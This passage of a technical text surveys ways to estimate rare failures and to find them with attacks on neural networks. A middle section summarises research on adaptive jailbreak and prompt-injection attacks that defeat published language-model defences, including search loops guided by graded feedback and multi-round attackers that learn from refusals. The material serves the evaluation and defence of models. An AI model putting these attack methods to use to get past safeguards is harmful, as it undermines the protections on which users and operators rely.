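If there is a second cube of failures, of side 0.02, somewhere outside the box, the true failure probability is 33 times higher, but the tester gets the same estimate with the same small estimated error. Drawing half of the inputs from the whole space makes the method unbiased again, but it hardly helps, because those 5,000 draws will almost certainly miss the second cube, and if one hits it, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 5,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the proposal produces plenty of failures.

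No choice of $q$ avoids this if the failures could be anywhere, just as a tester who chooses inputs cleverly is still unlikely to find failures hidden in one randomly picked cell of the input space. All of the saving comes from correctly assuming where the failures are, and relying on that assumption means losing the distribution-free guarantee.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a guess about the location of failures, but it does need a score that says how close an input is to failing. Let $s(x)\ge0$ mean failure, and choose levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$. Then

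$$\Pr[s(x)\ge0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s(x)\ge L_k\,\big|\,s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If the levels are close together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The adaptive version picks the levels as it runs:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from $D$ and sort them by score.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. (If $D$ isn't uniform, the rule for accepting steps also has to preserve its proportions.)
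4. Sort the new inputs and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

Suppose the score rises steadily towards the small cube of failures. The first level keeps the inputs in a cube of side 0.63 around it, which has a tenth of the volume. The next levels keep cubes of side 0.40, 0.25 and so on. After ten levels the side is 0.01, and the estimate is $0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$. With 1,000 steps per copy, this takes about 90 million runs of the component. If the steps make the copies independent, the typical error is about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need about a trillion runs to be as precise.

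The score has to guide samples towards the failures. If it is flat everywhere outside the cube, the surviving samples move at random and the method has no advantage over plain random sampling.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their main test checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Complete solvers had already established that 172 of the properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling missed 8 even with ten billion draws per property. Where plain sampling could produce a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. Splitting also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5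 to 15 minutes per estimate.

Both methods correctly returned zero for the 328 properties that cannot fail, but a result of zero does not prove that failure is impossible. If there are no failures, splitting would keep adding levels forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate drops below a floor, and report zero. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Reaching the floor means that the search passed through many levels without finding a failure. It does not give statistical confidence that the failure probability is below that number, in the way the zero-failure bound would.

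A non-zero estimate can also be inaccurate. In theory, the method is unbiased if the score varies continuously and the copies at each level are perfect random samples. In practice, the copies are produced by taking a finite number of steps from a few ancestors, and images needed more steps than small inputs did. Keeping half of the inputs at each level, instead of a tenth, also biased the estimates for the rarest failures, though the errors were small compared with the differences between properties. Webb and colleagues accept that the method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, because the failures could lie in a region whose probability is below the floor or zero.

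### Rare outputs of language models

Text is harder to handle than five numbers because a prompt can't be changed by a small step in any direction. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random prompts from eight simple distributions to language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular rare one. The models were small enough that they could run each one on 4.3 billion prompts to get the true probabilities, and they picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator got only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

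Two of the estimators use importance sampling. One raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token pushes the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, using steps from a known jailbreak attack, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

The other two estimators do not require finding a prompt that produces the target token. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the leading token's score follows a normal distribution, and estimates the failure probability from the tail. The other, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each first part with every second part across the samples. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but the estimate is correct only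 if the two parts are independent.

The table gives the typical error as a multiplicative factor, calculated from the squared log-scale errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
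| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of five is still useful when the alternative is to report zero. But these figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Raw estimates were often zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing a real model for a rare failure would have no true probabilities to fit a curve to. The prompts were also strings of independently drawn tokens, and the "failure" was a single token, whereas a dangerous answer may run to several pages.

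Despite the results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimators that don't search. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but anyone who treats the hash as random can write down the probability immediately. It is hard to know when such an assumption is true. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with more samples but leveled off while still worse than importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton attribute this to its independence assumption.

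Papers from 2026 address several of these weaknesses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies multilevel splitting to language models, with levels that adapt to the scores. It reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, and that the independence assumption mostly leads to overestimates. Other methods fix the prompt and look for rare answers among the model's possible continuations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a random walk that edits a finished answer piece by piece. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers and repeatedly shift the sampling budget to the unfinished ones that seem most likely, based on the model's internal state, to end in the rare event. They found this more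 efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, and it doesn't require training a separate proposal distribution. These methods work on more realistic outputs than a single token, but an estimate for one prompt doesn't show how often users send prompts like it.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of prompts to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. A language model's output is partly random, so each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has one. This probability is more informative than a pass or a fail, and for a specific output the tester can compute it without waiting for the model to produce that output.

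The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. It relies on extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Under the Gumbel, one of the standard limiting forms, $-\ln p$ for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has $-\ln p=16$, so $p$ is about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has $-\ln p=8$, so $p$ is about one in 3,000. If $-\ln p$ keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of 1.8 percent and the worst of 100,000 will have one of 13.5 percent.

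Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must be very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, versus 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a key ingredient, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

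They tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion would span six. They expect the method to extend to such scales, but nobody can check that before release. The forecast also assumes that the ten worst test queries belong to the same tail of the distribution as the worst query in use. If one query in 100 million contained a phrase that makes the model comply every time, 1.2 billion queries a week would produce 12 such failures a week, and the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary queries would give no hint of them.

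### The CLEVER score

The same kind of extrapolation has a longer history with image classifiers, where critics have shown precisely how it can go wrong. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to know how far an adversary must move an image $x_0$ to change its label. If $c$ is the current label and $f_j$ is the score for label $j$, they proved that no change shorter than

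$$\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

can do it. Here $L_j$ is the steepest slope of $f_c-f_j$ in the region around the image. With a lead of 2 and a slope of at most 4, the adversary has to move the image by at least 0.5. The result is a true worst-case guarantee, for anyone who knows $L_j$.

Finding the steepest slope of a large network is very hard, so the CLEVER score estimates it. It measures the slope at random points near the image, takes the largest value in each batch, fits an extreme-value distribution with an upper limit to these maxima, and uses that limit as $L_j$.

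Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a simple counterexample. If every pixel value is rounded to one of 256 levels before it reaches an easily fooled classifier, the classifier behaves almost as before and is still easy to fool. The rounding function is flat everywhere except at the jumps between levels, so the slope at a random point is almost surely zero, and CLEVER gives the classifier an extremely high robustness score. The theorem excludes sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp satisfies it, and the ramps can be narrow enough for any number of random points to miss them.

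*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply by the score's developers, argues that measuring slopes at many random points makes the method likely to escape a region where the slope vanishes, and that using the network's raw scores avoids another common cause of vanishing slopes. It acknowledges that layers like the rounding step need separate treatment. The reply is reasonable for a network that nobody designed to mislead the score, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Escape is likely only for typical networks, and a user can't tell from a good score whether the network is typical.

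### Repeated tries

A small failure probability per try can still be a large one for somebody who tries often. If the tries are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that has passed all 2,995 tests may still give unsafe answers to 0.1 percent of requests. At that rate, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 9.5 percent over 100 requests, 63 percent over 1,000 and 99.995 percent over 10,000. When the requests are different queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit an unsafe answer. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 20 on average.

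If tries are not independent, the formula can overstate or understate the chance of success. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it again achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each answer can do better than the formula predicts. Suppose a harmful request succeeds only with the right one of 100 roles, the right one of 100 formats and the right one of 100 wordings. A random combination has a one in a million chance of working, so 300 random tries have a 0.03 percent chance of success. If the refusals become a little less firm whenever one of the three choices is right, the attacker can find the right role first, then the format, then the wording, and is certain to succeed within 300 tries.

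Here the attacker is using multilevel splitting. The three probabilities of 1 in 100 still multiply to one in a million, but the total number of tries needed is only the sum of the tries for each stage. Once a combination works, the attacker can reuse it or share it, so the next try has a far higher chance of success than one in a million. How much an attacker gains depends on how much the system's answers reveal. If a backdoor opens only for one exact string of 40 characters and gives the same refusal to every other string, each failed try shows the attacker only that this string doesn't work.

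## Searching for failures with adversarial attacks

An attacker who learns from each try needs far fewer tries than one who guesses at random, and a tester can search the same way. Attack search gives each input a score that is lower the closer the component comes to violating the property, then uses optimization to find inputs with lower scores.

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, searched for failures in the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 fails when "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score, so the search looks for inputs that minimize that score. It draws random inputs from the box that the precondition allows and runs the network on each. If none is a failure, it shrinks the box around one of the best inputs, cutting away worse ones, and draws again. It stops when it finds a failure, runs out of time or has shrunk the box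 to almost nothing. Across ten properties, the search found a failure in every case where other tools had reported one, and it was often orders of magnitude faster.

A failure found this way disproves a worst-case claim, but a search that finds nothing does not prove it, since the box may have shrunk around the wrong spot. Das and Mohalik therefore suggest running the attack first and leaving the remaining cases to a complete solver, which can also find failures. They knew their search had missed nothing only because solvers had already settled the same cases. Testers of large classifiers and language models usually have no solver results to check against.

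### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's weights to work out which way to move. Take an image $x_0$ with correct label $y$, and let the adversary change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. The attack starts at $x_0$ or at a random point close to it, and repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

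The loss $L$ grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The signs of its gradient $\nabla_x L$ show whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Each step moves every pixel value by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $P_S$ then returns any value outside its permitted range to the nearest end of that range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit on its total change is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive for that pixel value, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then keeps it at 108.

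Each step of a gradient-based attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels the image has. Random search would need thousands of runs to provide as much information about how to change the image.

PGD can still miss nearby failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these misses to the fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. With a fixed step size, the loss tended to level off early, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

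The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L=-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The classifier computes this probability from one score per label. If there are two labels and the correct one leads by 1, $p_y$ is 73 percent. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any decision, but it brings $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One published classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs had this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30 percent on unchanged images and 79.67 percent under an attack that used cross-entropy, so it seemed highly robust. With a different loss, the attack cut its accuracy to 41.16 percent.

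### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences stop PGD by making the gradient useless, without removing the failures. The rounding step that made the CLEVER score misleading has this effect. An attacker can get around it by running the network with the rounding step but computing the gradient as if the step were absent. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

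In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper describes three ways a defence can hide the gradient and gives an attack for each.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers of each had tried to evaluate it adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

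### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test whose result does not depend on the tester's skill or patience. They first repaired PGD. Their version starts with a large step size and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far. For the loss, they used a ratio of scores,

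$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom equally, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

AutoAttack combines this attack with three others. The first is the repaired PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the most damaging change of a fixed size. The third, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random tries and uses no gradient. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

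The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 classifiers when each pixel value can change by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Score ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against PGD | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
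| Jacobian regularization | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Any one of these attacks can fail badly on a particular classifier. FAB found no failures for k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at 79.28 percent, the same as on unchanged images, while the random search did best. The random search did worst on Jacobian regularization. Because the attacks succeed on different images, combining them gives a lower robust accuracy than the best single attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 classifiers, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

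Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It can't be more than a minimum, because later attacks have found failures it missed. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on every entry and records any lower robust accuracy that a more specialized attack achieves. For k-Winners-Take-All, more restarts lowered the measured robust accuracy from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. An earlier figure for the same, unchanged classifier was 52.4 percent. Both of the higher figures were far above the true share of robust images.

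The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, compared with 44.04 percent for a well-known 2018 network trained against PGD and zero for an undefended one. It misclassifies about 6 of every 100 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack finds failures for another 20. The second entry would rank first under AutoAttack alone, with 75.28 percent, but its accuracy falls to 73.10 percent under an attack that accounts for the extra operation its developers added to the network.

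For one entry much further down, RobustBench also gives a certified accuracy of 32.24 percent, meaning that a proof rules out failures on that share of images. The classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, so the attack can have missed failures on at most 0.4 percent of images. However, the classifier is right about only 44.73 percent of unchanged photographs. RobustBench gives no such proof for the top entries, and nobody knows how much a better attack would lower their accuracy.

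### Attacks on language-model defences

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why the same kind of test is harder for language models. An attacker can usually send any text, so there is no small perturbation set to search. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes gradients much less useful than they are for pixels. It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Testers often use another language model as a judge, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge. An apparent failure therefore refutes a safety claim about a language model only if it was judged correctly.

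There are two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a calendar entry.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026). Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, which relied on fixed collections of attack texts or on general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

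Their attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring the results, and using the promising ones to propose more. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier candidates, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues note that grading only success or failure would reduce the method to random search. The grades serve the same purpose as the score in multilevel splitting. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model gets five tries per session over 32 sessions, and training updates its weights between sessions. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

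The table compares success rates under fixed or weak attacks with those under the strongest automated attack. For agent defences, the fixed attack is a single template that Nasr and colleagues ran themselves. The weak-attack figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), which describes the paper's chart.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
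|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 5% | 96% |
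| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a secret task | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with another request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it carried out instead of the user's. This accuracy was about as high as without a defence.

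Most of the agent defences in the table protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed template succeeded against the undefended model 30 percent of the time, so Spotlighting and Model Armor hardly helped even against the template. PIGuard was the most resistant to attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. The template never succeeded against the model, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75 percent of cases without a defence and in 47 to 81 percent with one. When the search succeeded against the undefended model, it typically needed 58 queries.

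Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each case while the search ran only once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

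### Attackers that learn over several rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the model's answers. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and another model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all its earlier attempts and the answers to them, while the defender starts afresh each round. A program checks each answer for a specific violation, such as revealing a protected password.

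Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. Counting only the first round, attackers succeeded in 0 percent of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1 percent against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent, and they were still rising when the rounds ran out. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent, which the later full text revised.)

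An attacker with 15 tries is more likely to succeed than one with a single try, even without learning anything between tries, so Jain and colleagues also ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the answers succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with 15 tries but no memory succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 successes against none is still a large difference.

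Some weaknesses that an adversary could target can't be seen in the averages. Opus and GPT-5.4 have similar overall rates, but in a larger test of one scenario, attackers got a previous user's secret out of Opus in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 for Gemini. In another, a forged claim of authority led Gemini to accept a research paper in 26 of 60 battles, compared with one for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus.

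### Whether sampling attacks gives a bound

It is tempting to treat a large number of attack attempts as a random sample. If 2,995 attempts all fail, the zero-failure bound would put the chance of success below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This reasoning is valid for one particular claim. Fix an attacker $A$ and a budget $b$, such as 15 rounds, and draw the situation $x$ at random from a stated distribution $D$. Then $n$ independent runs without a success support

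$$\Pr_{x\sim D,\;A}\big[A\text{ succeeds on }x\text{ within }b\big]\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95 percent confidence. The probability is over both the situation and the attacker's own random choices. If the attacker learns between rounds, each run counts as one test, just as a whole aircraft encounter does.

The formula bounds how often a particular attacker and component together produce a failure, so a different attacker needs its own bound. In the scenario with the research paper, GPT-5.4 attacked Gemini 20 times without success. The zero-failure bound for 20 runs is 13.9 percent, which may well be correct for GPT-5.4 as the attacker. But Gemini succeeded in 15 of 20 battles when it attacked itself, and Opus succeeded in 11 of 20 against Gemini.

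The memory experiment gives the same result when the attackers' method changes. Thirty-six failures by attackers without memory support an upper bound of 8 percent on the success rate of attackers of that kind. The same models, given memory and the same number of tries, succeeded 36 percent of the time.

The density-ratio problem arises again here. A better attacker is better because it writes texts that the old one almost never wrote, so the old bound does not carry over to it. Li, Han and colleagues found such a gap in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). People who attacked over several turns had success rates above 70 percent against defences that had reported single-digit rates, mostly from automated single-turn attacks.

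A tester could instead sample attackers, for example by inviting the public to a competition. The result would then apply to people like those who took part. But a low success rate gives little assurance when successful attackers can publish what they found. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, 0.2 percent of submitted texts got past GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. That rate is a valid estimate of how often a typical submission works, but someone who copies a successful one can expect to do far better. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attack sequences against the model those sequences had originally beaten, 67 percent of trials succeeded.

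Only 12 percent of those replays succeeded against a different model. Attacks that worked on last year's model may therefore fail on this year's because they were written for the older one, and a tester who relies on them will underestimate the danger.

### What a claim about one attacker is worth

A claim limited to a stated attacker and budget is still useful for comparing two versions of a component. If the same search succeeds in 40 percent of cases against the old version and 10 percent against the new one, the new version is harder for that search to break. It may not be harder for other attackers to break, especially if the developer trained it on the failures that search found.

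Such a claim also helps a provider estimate how much effort an attack takes. If an attack takes about 60 queries and the provider suspends an account after 20 suspicious ones, the attacker needs three accounts instead of one. That will deter casual users. Willison doubts that it does more, arguing that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. But Willison also thinks OpenAI has a real advantage in running a central service, because it can monitor all its traffic for new attacks and block them soon after they appear. Requiring more queries per attack helps more when each attack works only for a short time. It helps much less when a model's weights are public, because an attacker can make unlimited attempts in private.

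The statement has to include the number of tries, how much information the attacker had about the defence, and whether the defender kept a memory of earlier rounds. Without these details, the same success rate could describe very different levels of safety. Against MELON protecting a Llama model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when it had no information about the defence and 95 percent when it had full information. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers succeeded in 57 percent of battles when the defender started afresh each round and 31 percent when it kept a memory of earlier rounds.

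It also matters whether the budget covers one run of the search or many, since repeated runs are more likely to succeed. Nasr and colleagues ran their search once per case and expect several runs would do much better, because results varied a lot from run to run.

A search can stop making progress even when there are failures left to find. Their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and people then solved the cases it had not. PGD also levels off on image classifiers that other attacks break completely.

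Automated attackers make these claims easier to state and to check. Human attackers get tired, learn from one another and differ widely in skill, so no two competitions sample the same population. With an automated attacker, a tester can run the same attack program with the same model a thousand times and report a proper confidence bound, and someone else can repeat the test. Using several attackers can also find more failures. For each defender, the three attacker models in Jain and colleagues' benchmark together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they used three times as many battles.

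Automation also makes an attack's measured success rate go out of date sooner. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that fitting an attack to a defence would always take a person. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues still chose the scoring rules by hand, but language models did much of the fitting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their search candidates, and anyone can now run the same loop with a stronger model. A success rate from 2025 therefore no longer measures what an attacker can do, even if the defended system has not changed. Some attacking models also refuse to write attacks, as Jain and colleagues point out, so a low success rate can reflect the attacker's training as much as the defender's strength.

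Nasr and colleagues conclude that empirical tests "cannot prove that a defense is robust" and can only fail to break it. Their search left out one kind of defence, in which an agent fixes its whole plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can add a step to the plan. In most of the selected scenarios, an injection against such an agent is certain to fail, no matter who writes it or how many tries they have. But such an agent can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

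## Solvers that check every input in a set

An attack runs the component on only some of the inputs, so it cannot rule out failures on the rest. To rule them out, a solver has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

### Covering the set with a grid

The simplest proof of this kind runs the component on a grid of points and uses a known limit on how fast its output can change. Take a score that is positive when the property holds, and suppose that moving each input by at most $h$ changes the score by at most $Lh$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. If the score at a grid point is above $Lh$, every input within $h$ of that point in each coordinate passes too. Each grid point settles a cube of side $2h$, so covering a unit cube in $d$ dimensions takes

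$$N=\left(\frac{1}{2h}\right)^{d}$$

points. With $L=10$ and scores above 0.1 at every grid point, $h$ can be 0.01, which means 50 points along each dimension. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is 312.5 million runs, which is feasible for such a small network. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, it is about $10^{1332}$.

Random points can replace the grid. If there is a failure somewhere, every input within 0.01 of it scores at most 0.1, so a sample that lands there reveals the failure. With five inputs, about 940 million random points would include such a sample with 95 percent probability. If the failure is in a corner of the cube, 32 times as many are needed. A tester who knows $L$ can therefore make a worst-case claim from random samples, but only at a stated confidence. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural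 Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) proves a bound of this form and notes that it becomes too loose to be useful in high dimensions. The number of samples grows exponentially with $d$, as does the number of grid points.

Both methods treat the network as if it could be at its steepest everywhere. Following the network's actual arithmetic gives much better results.

### A network with two neurons

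Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The property is that $y$ stays below 4.5.

Interval bounds are the quickest method to try. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 4. Adding the upper bounds gives $y\le6$, which doesn't settle the question. The bound is loose because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$, and $h_2$ reaches 4 only when $x_2=-1$.

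A linear relaxation keeps track of that conflict by bounding each neuron with a straight line in the inputs. The second neuron needs no approximation, since its input is never negative and so $h_2=x_1-x_2+2$. The first neuron's input can have either sign. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU curve lies below the line that joins its two end points, so $h_1\le\frac12(x_1+x_2)+1$. Adding the two gives

$$y\;\le\;1.5x_1-0.5x_2+3\;\le\;5,$$

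where the right-hand bound comes from the corner $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$. This is better than 6 but still inconclusive. Running the network at that corner gives $y=4$, so the corner isn't a failure either.

The solver now splits on the first neuron. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, the neuron is on, and $y=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2+2)=2x_1+2\le4$. If $x_1+x_2<0$, the neuron is off, and $y=x_1-x_2+2\le4$. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 4 and the property holds. If the property had required $y$ to stay below 3.5, running the network at the corner would already have produced a counterexample.

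Branch and bound repeatedly bounds the output, tests the input that looks most likely to violate the property, and splits the problem into cases if neither step gives an answer. Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative need splitting, but $k$ of them can produce up to $2^k$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$ if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network need it. In practice there are far fewer, because many neurons stay on or off throughout a small region and a good relaxation resolves many cases without further splitting.

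Loose bounds on one layer carry over into the bounds on the next. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, the true output of a network with two layers of two neurons ranges from −33 to 18.9. The relaxation gives a range of −42 to 24.3, and intervals give −56 to 32.

### Three families of solvers

Complete solvers differ mainly in how they bound each case and choose the next split. Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, builds on the simplex method for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a neuron only when the repairs keep failing.

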